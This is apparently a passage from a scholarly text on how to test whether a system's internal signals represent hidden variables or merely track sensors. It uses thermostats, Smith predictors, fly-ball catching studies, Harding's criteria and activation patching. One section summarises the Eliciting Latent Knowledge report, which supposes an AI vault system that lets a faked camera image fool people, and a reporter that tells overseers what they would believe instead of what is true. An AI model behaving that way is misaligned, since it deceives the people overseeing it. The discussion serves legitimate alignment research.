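The model has risen from 20 to 21.97, so the estimate is 20 + 1.97, which is correct. Now suppose the heating stays at 20 but a cold spell with d = −5 begins at time zero. The room cools to 18.03 degrees in half an hour. The model receives only commands, so it stays at 20, and so does the estimate. A Smith predictor compensates for the delay in seeing the effects of the controller's actions, but it still registers disturbances late. An offset measurement on its estimate should therefore peak near zero when the heater is changing the temperature, and at the sensor delay when the weather is changing it. Pooling the two kinds of recording would obscure this difference.

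In *The emulation theory of representation*, Grush (2004) bases a general theory of the mind on a similar mechanism, which he calls an emulator. It is the circuit he and Clark had described earlier, which uses a copy of the command to the arm to predict feedback. To handle disturbances and noise, Grush builds the emulator into a Kalman filter, the state estimator that the occlusion tests used as a standard. He explains imagined movement as the emulator running by itself while the brain suppresses both the real movement and the corrections from the senses.

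An emulator could be a lookup table of past commands and the feedback that followed them, or it could be what Grush calls an articulated model, with a component for each important variable of the body, such as the angle of the elbow. Either would help a controller with late feedback, and Grush says the difference does not matter for this purpose. It does matter to someone looking for a representation, because an articulated model has a state that stands for the elbow's angle and interacts with the other states, while a lookup table may have nothing that stands for the angle except its output.

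Grush takes some of his evidence from an experiment by Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan in which people moved a hand they could not see and then judged where it was. They overestimated how far it had moved. The error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to a second, then shrank for longer movements. A slightly biased emulator would produce this pattern if it ran uncorrected at first and feedback from the arm began to correct it later.

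### Compensation from the rate of change

A signal can also reach the present without any model of what drives the variable. If a sine wave has a period of 40 steps and readings are 5 steps late, the readings lag by 5/40 of a cycle, or 45 degrees. A simple correction is to add the delay times the reading's rate of change:

estimate = late reading + 5 × rate of change.

The wave's rate of change is a quarter of a cycle ahead of the wave, and its amplitude per step is 2π/40 = 0.157 times the wave's. Multiplying by the delay of 5 steps gives 0.785. Adding this term to the late reading gives an estimate that is ahead of the reading by the angle whose tangent is 0.785, about 38 degrees. The delay is 45 degrees, so the estimate still lags the present value by 7 degrees, less than one step. Its amplitude is √(1 + 0.785²) = 1.27 times the original, an overshoot of 27 per cent.

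In an offset measurement, this signal would peak at about −1, close enough to zero to be mistaken for compensation by a model. The usual score would also miss the inflated amplitude, because a newly trained probe scales the signal down. A probe trained while the variable was not changing would reveal the inflated amplitude.

A trained network could do better still. For this wave, 0.71 times the late reading plus 4.5 times its rate of change gives the present value exactly. Those two weights depend on the wave's period, so they contain some information about how the variable behaves, but none about why. If the period fell to 20 steps, the same weights would give an estimate that lagged the present value by 27 degrees and overshot its amplitude by 58 per cent.

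Brains may compensate for visual delays in a comparable way. *Position representations of moving objects align with real-time position* reports that the positions decoded from people's early visual responses lined up with where a moving object actually was. In *Spike-timing dependent plasticity partially compensates for neural delays in a multi-layered network*, Sexton, Burkitt and Hogendoorn (2023) simulated layers of motion-sensitive neurons with a local learning rule, which adjusts each connection according to the timing of the spikes on either side of it. They found that the rule made up for part of the accumulated delay. Neither result requires the visual system to model whatever is moving the object.

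### The prediction illusion

Perceptual control theorists have turned this point into a general objection. *The prediction illusion* (2025) argues that much behaviour that looks predictive needs no prediction. For example, a baseball fielder can reach a high ball coming straight towards them without calculating where it will land. The fielder backs up when the rise of the ball's image speeds up and runs in when it slows down. This keeps the image rising at a steady speed and brings the fielder to where the ball comes down.

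Similarly, a person following a swinging target with a cursor could use ordinary negative feedback to close the gap between the cursor and the target's extrapolated position. But extrapolation from velocity doesn't easily explain why people lag much less behind a regular swing than behind an irregular target, which also has a velocity. They may be using the regularity itself, or relying on velocity only when it predicts the target's position well.

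In the same journal issue, Parr, Ramstead and Friston defend internal models in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (2025). On their account, a motor command is a prediction of what the moving body will feel, and reflexes move the body until the prediction is true. "Prediction" here means whatever a model implies about the sensations arriving now, so it need not refer to the future. To handle delays, they propose that the nervous system represents velocities, accelerations and higher rates of change along with positions. The brain can use these like the terms of a Taylor series to project a short time ahead. Parr and colleagues regard their theory as largely compatible with perceptual control theory, though they note that other articles in the issue disagree.

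The first two terms of that series are the late reading and the delay times its rate of change. Both sides can therefore accept the same arithmetic for the sine wave, and they disagree mostly about whether to call it prediction. They may still disagree about the room whose heating has just gone up. For the first half hour, the late reading stays at 20 and all its rates of change are zero, so extrapolating from the readings can't give 21.97. A signal that climbs towards 21.97 during that half hour must depend on the command, and because it climbs gradually, it can't be just a copy of the command. Perceptual control theorists could still say that a sufficiently gentle controller doesn't need such a signal. That is often true, which is a reason to check whether each system has one.

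### Changing the delay or the heater without warning

The experimenter can also distinguish the mechanisms by changing something they depend on. Suppose the experimenter raises the heating from 20 to 25, as before, and compares three signals with the true temperature an hour and a half later. In one version, the thermometer's delay has doubled to an hour without warning. In another, the delay is still half an hour, but a fault halves the effect of the extra heating. The table gives each signal's error in degrees, negative where the signal is too low.

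| Signal | Usual conditions | Delay doubled, before relearning | Delay doubled, after relearning | Extra heat halved, before relearning | Extra heat halved, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late reading | −0.72 | −1.92 | −1.92 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Reading plus delay × rate of change | +0.20 | −0.40 | +1.12 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Smith predictor | 0 | −1.19 | 0 | +0.36 | 0 |

The heater fault is the more useful change. It halves the errors of the first two signals, because the temperature moves half as far, and they have nothing to relearn. Only the Smith predictor becomes less accurate and then recovers, because its model still uses the old amount of heat at first. Doubling the delay is harder to interpret. The rate-of-change rule gets worse once it has the right delay, because it extends a steep early slope for a whole hour. A network that learned from its errors would probably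 settle on a smaller weight.

The weights should stay frozen for the first measurement, and training can then resume. Freezing may not prevent all relearning, because a recurrent network's activity or the earlier readings in a transformer's context could carry information about the new delay.

Grush expects emulators to relearn slowly, because limbs grow and muscles weaken. He uses this to explain why some amputees can move their phantom limb and others cannot. Those who can't move it were often paralyzed in that limb before the amputation. During the paralysis, every command to move was followed by feedback that the limb had not moved, and the emulator would have learned this. Amputation without prior paralysis removes the feedback, so nothing contradicts the emulator's predictions.

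Streng, Popa and Ebner (2018), in *Modulation of sensory prediction error in Purkinje cells during visual feedback manipulations*, recorded from Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, while two monkeys kept a cursor inside a moving target. The cursor followed the hand 100 or 200 milliseconds late, so the hand's position is the variable and the cursor is its late reading. In 30 cells, firing was related to the distance between cursor and target, sometimes leading it, sometimes lagging it and sometimes both. The delay moved the leading peak in this relationship earlier relative to the cursor, by an average of 118 milliseconds for the shorter delay and 206 for the longer. This shift was about as large as the delay, so the leading signal had stayed aligned with the hand. The lagging peak did not move significantly and stayed aligned with the cursor.

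When the researchers instead hid the cursor whenever it was inside the target, the lagging signal weakened but the leading one did not. Streng and colleagues take this as evidence that the cells carry both the predictions and the feedback that a forward model needs. The lagging signal looks like a tracker. The leading one is harder to classify, because a copy of the motor command would also stay aligned with the hand's movement. Changing how far the hand moves for a given command, as with the fault in the heater, would help to classify it.

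Improvement with practice doesn't identify the mechanism either. In *Adaptation to visual feedback delays in manual tracking* (2006), Miall and Jackson had seven people practise following unpredictable targets for an hour a day over five days, with visual feedback delayed by 300 milliseconds. The delay disrupted the participants' tracking at first, but they adapted to it. From the frequencies in the participants' movements, Miall and Jackson concluded that the participants were not using a Smith predictor.

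### Recurrent networks with late feedback

Feulner, Perich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning*, trained a recurrent network to move a simulated hand along straight paths. The network received the hand's distance from the ideal path as feedback, delayed by 120 milliseconds. When they rotated the network's output by 30 degrees, the hand set off in the wrong direction, and the network began to correct the movement only once the delayed feedback arrived. The network needed its recurrent connections to handle the delay. With a learning rule driven by the same feedback, it also learned over many trials to start the hand in the right direction.

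Feulner and colleagues emphasize that the network adapted without an explicit forward model. This is good evidence that a controller with late feedback doesn't need a separate module for prediction, but weaker evidence that the network predicts nothing, because its recurrent connections could keep a record of recent output and use it to estimate where the hand is now. An experimenter could look for such an estimate in the first 120 milliseconds of a movement, before any feedback about it has arrived. If the experimenter then pushed the hand unexpectedly, an estimate based on the network's own output should not reflect the push until feedback about it arrived.

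The expected offset for a tracker is less obvious when a network's sensors have different delays. *A context-free model of savings in motor learning* describes 40 recurrent networks, each controlling six muscles of a simulated arm. The networks receive hand position 70 milliseconds late, but muscle lengths and velocities only 20 milliseconds late. Since muscle lengths largely determine where the hand is, a signal that matches hand position best at −20 milliseconds may look as if it has compensated for 50 milliseconds of visual delay when it is only tracking the faster sensor.

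A peak ahead of the present also needs a baseline, because the present value of most variables helps predict the next one. In *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, Gupta and Tabas (2026) trained recurrent networks to remove noise from sequences of notes in Bach's music, a task that required them to output only the current notes. They then froze each network and trained a new linear readout to predict the next notes. Their strictest baseline was a model without memory that predicted the next notes from the true current notes alone.

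At moderate noise, the readout from a 64-unit network beat this baseline, so the network carried information about the next notes that the current notes did not supply. At low noise, the readout did no better than the baseline. A network can pass clear readings straight through, but when the readings are noisier it gains by using earlier ones. The same may be true of delays, in which case a network trained with delays too short to affect its performance would gain little by learning to compensate for them.

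Gupta and Tabas conclude that the networks rely on prediction to perceive. But they trained their readout to predict, so it shows only that the networks' activity contains information about the next notes. The networks remove noise better than a memoryless model, which suggests that they use the past, but they could use it to remove noise without first predicting the next notes. To test whether they rely on prediction, an experimenter would have to alter the predictive part of the activity and see whether the network became worse at removing noise.

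## False-reading tests: making the sensor disagree with the variable

In a false-reading test, the experimenter gives the system a value that the variable doesn't have and checks whether the internal signal follows the reading or the variable. A late reading, by contrast, was correct when the thermometer took it. One false reading proves very little, even though this seems like the most direct test because the reading and the variable clearly differ.

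### Wrong about the room or right about the sensor

Suppose a room is at 20 degrees and someone holds a lamp near the thermometer until it reads 30. The thermostat's internal signal rises to 30 and the heater switches off. The signal is now wrong by 10 degrees if it represents the temperature of the room, but correct if it registers the state of the thermometer. Philosophers call the first kind of content distal, because it concerns something in the world, and the second proximal, because it concerns the system's own sensors. The signal could also represent something in between, such as the temperature of the air around the thermometer, which the lamp has heated.

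The heater's behaviour fits both descriptions. More false readings from the same thermometer wouldn't help decide between them, because both predict the same signal every time. This is a problem for the stand-in criterion, which requires that a signal be able to misrepresent. If following a bad sensor counts as misrepresenting, the requirement excludes almost nothing, since even the bend of a metal strip can misrepresent.

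A signal that stays at 20 isn't much easier to interpret. It may be following the room's actual temperature, but it may also be stuck, as in the constancy test, or the network may ignore that thermometer.

### Setting one source against another

A better design uses two thermometers and falsifies one at a time. With the room at 20 degrees, the experimenter makes thermometer A read 30 and leaves B alone, then does the reverse. A signal that copies A goes to 30 in the first trial and stays at 20 in the second. A signal that averages them equally goes to 25 in both. If A's random error has a standard deviation of 1 degree and B's of 2, the best way to combine them weights A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and a signal that does this goes to 28 when A is false and 22 when B is. The experimenter needs both trials because a signal that stays at 20 when A is false may be a copy of B.

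If a room at 20 degrees has three thermometers, a signal that takes the middle reading stays at 20 when the experimenter makes any one of them read 30. This makes it look more like a signal about the room. A sceptic can still say that it represents something proximal, the middle of the three readings. Making two thermometers read 30 would not settle the question, because the signal would go to 30 on either view.

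The experimenter can also make the reading contradict the system's own prediction. In the room from the delay tests, this could mean raising the heating while holding the thermometer reading at 20. A tracker would stay at 20, while a signal that uses the heater's setting should rise at least part of the way to the true temperature. The system must be able to recognize the contradiction. If the false reading falls by a degree an hour, it looks just like a cold spell, and a good estimator should follow it.

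Another design varies the input while the variable stays the same. Perceptual constancy is one version. In another, a network receives the temperature as a picture of a dial, as digits or as a sentence. The experimenter trains a readout on the dials, freezes it and applies it to the other two. If it still gives the right temperature, the signal follows something the three inputs share, and the experimenter can then show a dial at 30 beside digits at 20. The sceptic could say the signal is about "a dial at 20, or the digits 20, or the words for 20". This is harder to defend if the readout also works for a kind of input that the experimenter never used to train the network, because nobody could have put that input on the list beforehand. The sceptic can still add it afterwards, but "the temperature is 20" then describes the same facts much more briefly.

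### How far the signal moves

Most signals that combine a prediction with a reading will move part of the way to a false one. A state estimator, the standard for the occlusion tests, corrects itself by the rule

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction),

where K is the correction weight. With a prediction of 20, a false reading of 30 and a weight of 0.2, the new estimate is 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 22. If K is 1, the estimate goes to 30 and the signal is purely tracking its sensor. If K is 0, it stays at 20 whatever the thermometer reads, so it is running free. Between those extremes, coupling to the sensor is a matter of degree, and it would be arbitrary to pick a weight at which tracking ends and representation begins.

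The weight an estimator should give its sensor depends on how large the sensor's errors are compared with the prediction's. In a Kalman filter, the weight K is 0.2 when the sensor's typical error is twice the prediction's. With a nearly perfect thermometer, the weight should be close to 1, so a high weight isn't a fault, but a single false reading would make the estimator look like a metal strip. A more informative test is to make the thermometer noisier and give the network time to adjust. An estimator's weight should then fall, while a copy of the reading keeps a weight of 1.

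How long the false reading lasts also matters. If the reading stays at 30 and the estimator's model treats the room's temperature as constant, the estimate goes to 22, 23.6 and 24.9, and reaches 28.9 after ten steps, so a low weight only delays its approach to the false value. If the model instead has the temperature drift a fifth of the way back to an average of 20 at each step, the estimate settles at about 25.6, which matches neither the room's temperature nor the reading.

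To estimate K, the weight given to the reading in a trained network's signal, the experimenter makes two copies of the network with the same frozen parameters and the same history, so that their internal states are identical. One copy receives a reading of 20.5 degrees and the other 19.5. If the fixed readout then gives 20.1 and 19.9, a 1-degree change in the reading has changed the signal by 0.2 degrees, so K is about 0.2. Small changes keep the input within the range used in training.

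A mechanism that predicts nothing can produce the same weight. The table shows what happens in a room that stays at 20 after the sensor gives a single false reading of 30 and then reads correctly from step 2 onwards.

| Internal signal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reading | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average of the last five readings | 22 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| Estimator with a weight of 0.2 | 22 | 21.6 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
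| Free-running model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The average and the estimator are identical at step 1. They differ at later steps here, but an average that gives older readings steadily less weight would match the estimator's whole row. So the experimenter also has to test the other half of the rule, the prediction, by holding the readings fixed, changing the heater's setting, and checking whether the signal moves. An average of readings will not move.

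### Fly balls that break the laws of physics

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns baseball. The fielder's rule described in connection with the prediction illusion, which researchers call optical acceleration cancellation, has a simple geometry. Suppose a ball stays in the air for T seconds and approaches at a steady horizontal speed v. Ignoring air resistance, its height above eye level after t seconds is ½gt(T − t), where g is gravity. Its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation is the first quantity divided by the second, or

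gt/(2v),

which rises at a constant rate. For a 4-second flight at 10 metres per second, it rises by 0.49 every second. If the fielder stands 5 metres too far back, it rises by 0.42, 0.36 and 0.20 in the first three seconds, and if the fielder stands 5 metres too far forward, by 0.59, 0.72 and 1.64.

With a normal fly ball, a fielder who keeps this rate constant may run in much the same way as one who predicts the landing point. To tell the two apart, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. If gravity halved when the ball in the example reached its highest point, the ball would take 2.8 seconds to come down instead of 2 and would land about 8 metres further on. A fielder who had settled on a landing point at the start would be waiting in the wrong place, while one using the optical rule would see the image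 speed up and would back away.

Eight baseball players and four softball players from university teams took part, according to Brown University (2010). Each wore a headset and ran freely in a space 40 feet square while the researchers recorded the positions of the player's head and glove. The experiment tested whether fielders follow the optical rule, predict the ball's flight from a mental model, or run so that the ball's image follows a straight line. When the ball's flight was physically impossible, the players moved as the optical rule predicts. Warren concluded that fielders don't need to do "a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

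If that is right, the fielder regulates a proximal quantity, the changing angle at the eye, and needs no internal signal for the landing point. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, use the outfielder as a leading example of how people solve a task without internal representations. They recommend disturbing a system as the basic way to find out how it works, and want researchers to exhaust explanations based on perception and movement before proposing more complex internal processes.

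The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a fielder predicts once and then runs to the spot, which is equivalent to a correction weight of zero. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the fielder keeps revising the prediction. The headset showed the ball's true position in the virtual world, so that position was not a false reading. The change instead contradicted the expectation that a ball obeys gravity, and any predictor with a reasonable correction weight would have partly given up that expectation as the ball came down.

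### Replies from changed gravity

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) built a predictor of this sort in *The predictive outfielder*. It estimates the remaining flight time and the landing point from the ball's changing angle and apparent size, using assumed values for gravity and the ball's true size, and it updates the estimates as the fielder runs. They say that their model and the optical rule are nearly indistinguishable under normal gravity, which they assume for Fink's study. This seems right about ordinary flights but less convincing about the altered ones, which no ball could follow under normal gravity.

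In their own experiment, gravity was normal, 10 percent stronger or 10 percent weaker for the whole of each flight. They also varied the ball's size by 10 percent either way. Each participant faced 900 virtual balls, launched from 40 metres away and landing 3 metres from where the participant started. Each ball vanished after 90 percent of its flight. Participants had to keep heading for where it would land, and press a button when they thought it had come back down to eye height. They received no feedback. The analysis covered 11 people.

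Gravity changed the paths people took. When it was stronger than normal, they moved further away from the ball, as the predictive model expects of someone who overestimates the time left. The optical rule predicts a different pattern, and giving its controller extra adjustable parameters did not fix this. The best fit came from supposing that people combined the two values of gravity:

assumed gravity = w × Earth's gravity + (1 − w) × the simulated gravity,

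with w = 0.192. So when gravity was 10 percent stronger, they ran as if it were about 8 percent stronger. In the terms used above, this is a correction weight of about 0.8 on what they saw.

For the button presses, made after the ball had vanished, a weight of about 0.5 on Earth's gravity fitted better. The familiar size of a ball showed a similar pattern. It had no clear effect on running, but people pressed too early for large balls, as they would if they took a larger image to mean a closer ball of normal size. Prior expectations seem to have more influence once the evidence stops, as they would in a state estimator.

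These results are hard to explain if catching relies only on the optical rule, but they don't establish an inner model of gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards treating the prior as a description of the environment's constraints, and allow that some combination of optical variables could account for the results without an internally represented prior. The effect on button presses was also very small compared with the other variation in the data.

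Experiments with hidden fly balls also give some support to prediction. In *Catching What We Can't See*, people used a mouse to move a cartoon outfielder across a screen and clicked when they thought the ball had arrived. Some balls followed a normal parabola and others a modified path. Bosco and colleagues report that in fly-ball experiments with altered gravity, people new to the altered flights made errors as if they expected normal gravity. They also describe eye-tracking experiments in which a target's acceleration changed unexpectedly after a run of identical trials. People's eye movements responded to the change but were still influenced by the earlier trials, so the weight was again between 0 and 1.

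*Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) reviews a simulated outfielder by Belousov and colleagues, whose controller uses an extended Kalman filter to estimate the positions and velocities of the ball and the fielder. The controller then chooses where to run and where to look so as to make a catch likely. When it has enough time to watch the ball, its movements satisfy all the main optical rules, although it neither measures nor represents the angles in those rules. An experimenter who applied Powers's test to this controller might well conclude that it was regulating optical acceleration, even though its internal signals are estimates of distal quantities.

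This shows only that good agreement with an optical rule can't exclude such signals in human fielders, not that fielders have them. But fielders must have something besides the rule, because *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people's judgements of whether they could reach a ball were not based on cancelling optical acceleration.

Real balls can mislead fielders too. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes very high hits whose spin makes the path form loops or sharp points near the top. Even professionals may run back and forth under them, apparently because the odd path gives their optical strategy misleading input. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite these pop-ups as evidence that fielders follow the optical rule even in extreme cases. But a fielder who expected a parabola and kept revising the predicted landing point would presumably run back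 and forth as well, so the pop-ups probably don't favour either explanation.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu considered a case where, unlike in baseball, the reading is false on purpose. An AI system operates a vault's machinery to keep a diamond safe. One part of the system, the predictor, uses earlier camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show. People judge the actions by looking at the predicted footage.

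Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage looks perfect. A system that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good might even cover the camera. But to predict the footage accurately, the predictor may have had to infer that the diamond would be gone and a picture would be in front of the camera. The test is whether any signal inside the predictor still depends on where the diamond is when the image is fake.

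Christiano and colleagues imagine training a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training examples are scenes that people can judge correctly. One possible reporter would translate the predictor's internal information about the diamond into an answer. Another would predict what a person watching the footage would believe and give that as its answer. Both give the same answers on every training example, so people can't tell from a perfect score which one the training has produced. They give different answers only when the footage deceives people. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of training methods meant to favour the first reporter, and for each described a way it might still produce the second.

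This is the problem of distal and proximal content again, with the added difficulty that the person supplying the labels depends on the same camera. An experimenter who builds the vault, or a simulation of it, can avoid this difficulty by keeping a separate record of where the diamond is. The obvious test is then to remove the diamond and have the camera show a fake image of it. This test isn't enough on its own, because a signal that detects the fake image could be mistaken for one that represents the diamond.

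| Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Signal for the diamond | Signal for the image | Signal for a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | The diamond, correctly | On | On | Off |
| Gone | An empty stand, correctly | Off | Off | Off |
| Gone | A picture of the diamond | Off | On | On |
| In the vault | A picture of the diamond | On | On | On |
| In the vault | A picture of an empty stand | On | Off | On |

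A probe trained to distinguish the first row from the third might detect only whether there is a picture in front of the lens. The fourth row, in which someone puts up the picture but leaves the diamond alone, exposes this mistake. The fifth row checks that the signal also stays correct when there is a false report of theft.

The predictor needs some evidence of the deception, such as earlier footage of the thief carrying the picture or a planned action that moves it into place. Its internal signals can't contain more information about the diamond than its past inputs, actions and training provide. If the faked footage and everything before it are exactly what an undisturbed vault would have produced, a signal that matches the image has not failed the test, because the experimenter gave the predictor no evidence of the deception.

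This kind of test can't cover the hardest version of the problem. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with future systems that might tamper with a camera in ways nobody could recognize. In those cases there would be no separate record to check the signal against. Passing the test with a photograph in front of the lens would be encouraging, but the reporter might still answer as a human would when the deception was too subtle for the experimenter to create.

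### When the false reading changes the system

A false reading can disrupt a network in the same way a blank frame can. A jump from 20 to 30 degrees might do this if the room never warmed by more than half a degree per step during training. It helps to start with errors of about a degree and increase them gradually, checking at each size whether the activations stay within their usual range.

The network may also detect the conflict and change how it works. Many engineers design estimators to reject a reading that is too far from the prediction. Suppose an estimator predicts 20 degrees and gives a disagreement a weight of 0.2 if it is 5 degrees or less, and zero if it is larger. A false reading of 24 moves the estimate to 20.8, but a false reading of 30 leaves it at 20. An experimenter who tried only the larger error would report a free-running signal, although in ordinary use the thermometer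 corrects it at every step. Measuring the weight at several sizes of error would reveal the change.

Belousov's simulated outfielder switches similarly. Rothkopf and Hayhoe explain that it reacts to the ball or predicts its motion depending on how uncertain its observations are compared with its model, and on how long its reactions take compared with the flight. If people do the same, whether fielders predict may depend on the conditions, and Fink's players and Aguado and López-Moliner's participants could both have been behaving normally for their conditions.

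Adding false readings to the training data makes them familiar to the network, but the network can also learn to detect that particular kind of falsification. A network that has often seen thermometer A stick at 30 may learn to ignore A whenever it reads 30. It would then pass the test without estimating the room's temperature, so the experimenter should keep at least one kind of false reading out of training. Even then, the test changes the signal only by changing the input, which also changes everything else that depends on the input. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding avoids this problem with a criterion for misrepresentation that involves altering the activations directly.

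## Changing the signal while the variable is hidden

An internal signal can track a hidden variable accurately even if nothing else in the system depends on the signal. Suppose a thermostat has a data logger attached. When the thermometer fails, the logger estimates the room's temperature from the heater's setting and saves the estimate to a memory card, while the heater runs at a fixed half power. The logger would pass an occlusion test, but the thermostat doesn't use the estimate in place of the temperature to control the heater. A trained network could also contain a signal that nothing else in the network uses. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that an internal state can contain relevant, easily decoded information and still be causally inert. To find out whether a signal guides the action, the experimenter has to change the signal and leave everything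 else alone.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, worked out how to do this for language models. Harding divides a network in two at some layer. The upstream part turns an input into a vector of activations, and the downstream part turns that vector into an output. Whether the activations represent some property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular, depends on three criteria:

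1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A probe that predicts the property on new inputs establishes that the activations carry information about it. To test whether the downstream part uses that information, Harding defines an "ablate" intervention, which removes some of the information about the property and leaves other information in place. Because nobody knows how the downstream part decodes the activations, Harding uses many probes as proxies for it. The intervention must make all of these probes' predictions of the property less certain, while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties nearly unchanged.

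The output must then get worse "in an expected way". After the words "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If an ablation removes the information about grammatical number, each should get about 50 percent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, it may perform worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

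The same reasoning applies to a network that has to move a paddle to meet a hidden ball, which arrives equally often at height 3 or height 8. Before the ablation, a probe might assign 99 percent probability to the right height, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.08 bits. Afterwards, the uncertainty should be close to 1 bit, and the network should move the paddle to about 5.5 or pick 3 or 8 at random. If the paddle went to 12, that would suggest the ablation had damaged something else.

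For the third criterion, Harding defines a "correct" intervention, which moves the probes' answers towards the truth. If the output then improves in an expected way, the activations had misrepresented the property. In Harding's example, the language model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that its activations treat "waltzes" as a verb. If they do, changing the activations to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

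This also offers an answer to the puzzle of the lamp beside the thermometer, where the signal could be read as misrepresenting the room's temperature or as correctly representing the sensor's. Harding judges an output by how well it serves the task. If the task is to keep the room at 20 degrees, bending the heated metal strip back to the position it takes at 20 degrees improves the heater's output, so the strip was misrepresenting the room. This answer depends on how the task is described, since someone could say that the thermostat's task is to keep its thermometer at 20 degrees.

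The example also shows that an ordinary thermostat meets all three of Harding's criteria. The strip carries information about the temperature, regulation gets worse without it, and correcting it improves regulation. The criteria identify signals that a system uses, but they don't distinguish a signal that stands in for the variable from one that only tracks it. To make that distinction, the experimenter has to change the signal while the variable is hidden.

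### Should misrepresentation be a criterion?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps Harding's information criterion but drops the misrepresentation criterion. Yetman replaces the use criterion with three requirements: the system must be able to exploit the information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

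Harding included misrepresentation because a good explanation should cover a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure alone, because the result also depends on how the system uses the state. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they align its compass rose backwards. A driver whose map is right about the highways but wrong about everything else will do well by staying on the highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot misrepresent, since nobody can know something false.

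The maps do not seem to count against the criterion itself, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. A map with the wrong side streets clearly misrepresents them. But the maps are a problem for the "correct" intervention, because fixing the side streets would not help the second driver, so the test would miss the error.

An experimenter can avoid this by checking whether the action changes to what the system normally does when the signal has that value, whether or not that is an improvement. Imagine a network that always puts its paddle 2 units too low, so that when the ball is due at 3, the paddle goes to 1. If the experimenter changes the signal to 8, the paddle should go to 6, where this network normally puts it for a ball due at 8. Baker and colleagues would call the network's constant error misuse, and compare it to people in prism glasses, who have good visual information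 but reach to one side of an object.

The argument from knowledge is weaker. Only a true belief counts as knowledge, but Harding's criterion concerns the internal state, which could have been the same if the belief were false.

Yetman is right that a researcher could have good evidence of representation without seeing an error. For regulators, though, dropping the criterion makes little difference, because the thermostat's strip also meets the four conditions that Yetman offers as jointly sufficient.

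### Two hidden balls

The combined test has five steps:

1. Train a readout while the variable is visible, and freeze it.
2. Hide the variable and check that the readout still follows it.
3. Write into the signal the value it had at the same moment of another trial.
4. See whether the action suits the substituted value.
5. Show the variable again and see whether the signal returns to the true value.

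The second step matters because Watt's governor can pass the third and fourth. If someone disconnects the spindle and lifts the fallen arms to the angle for 57 revolutions per minute, the valve moves as it would at that speed. The arms control the valve, but they don't follow the engine's speed while it is hidden.

Taking the substituted value from a real trial ensures that the network can produce it by itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls this swap an interchange intervention, and other researchers call it activation patching.

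For example, two trials of a task like mental pong might have hidden balls at heights 1 and 6 at the moment of the swap. Both balls are rising by 1 unit per step with two steps to go, so they are due at 3 and 8. The network has 50 units, and one direction in its activation space carries the ball's height, at one unit of activation per unit of height. The experimenter replaces values in the trial whose ball is due at 3 with values from the other trial.

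A whole-state swap replaces the activations of all 50 units. The paddle should then go to 8, because neither ball is visible and nothing in the network now distinguishes the first trial from the second. This result reveals almost nothing about the signal, but the swap is a useful check for outside influences. If the paddle still goes to 3, something outside the 50 units must be guiding it. In a transformer, this could be stored activations from earlier inputs.

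The second kind of swap replaces only the part of the state along the probe's direction, which changes the state by 5 units. If the network uses this signal to place the paddle, the paddle should again go to 8.

As a control, the experimenter makes the same replacement along a random direction. If the paddle depends linearly on the activations, a random direction in the 50-dimensional space transfers a fiftieth of the effect on average, so the paddle goes to about 3.1. This control is slightly too weak, because it usually changes the activations less than the replacement along the probe's direction does. Harding suggests comparing an intervention with random ones that move the activations the same distance. In this network, a 5-unit push in a random direction typically shifts the paddle up or down by 5/√50, or about 0.7 units.

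| What sets the paddle | Whole-state swap | Swap along the probe's direction | Random push of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's signal | 8 | 8 | About 3 |
| Another signal in the same units | 8 | 3 | About 3 |
| The two signals equally | 8 | 5.5 | About 3 |
| The probe's signal, but any unusual state sends the paddle to the middle | 8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Something outside the units | 3 | 3 | 3 |

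Without the random push, the third and fourth rows would look the same. The experimenter should also repeat the swaps in both directions and with many pairs of heights. If any disturbance to a signal pushes the paddle upwards, replacing 3 with 8 might look like a success, but replacing 8 with 3 would not.

The readout has to keep running after the swap because a network might hold a second copy of the ball's height and use it to restore the signal before the paddle moves. The paddle would then go to 3 even though the network normally uses the signal, and the readout would show the signal returning to its old value.

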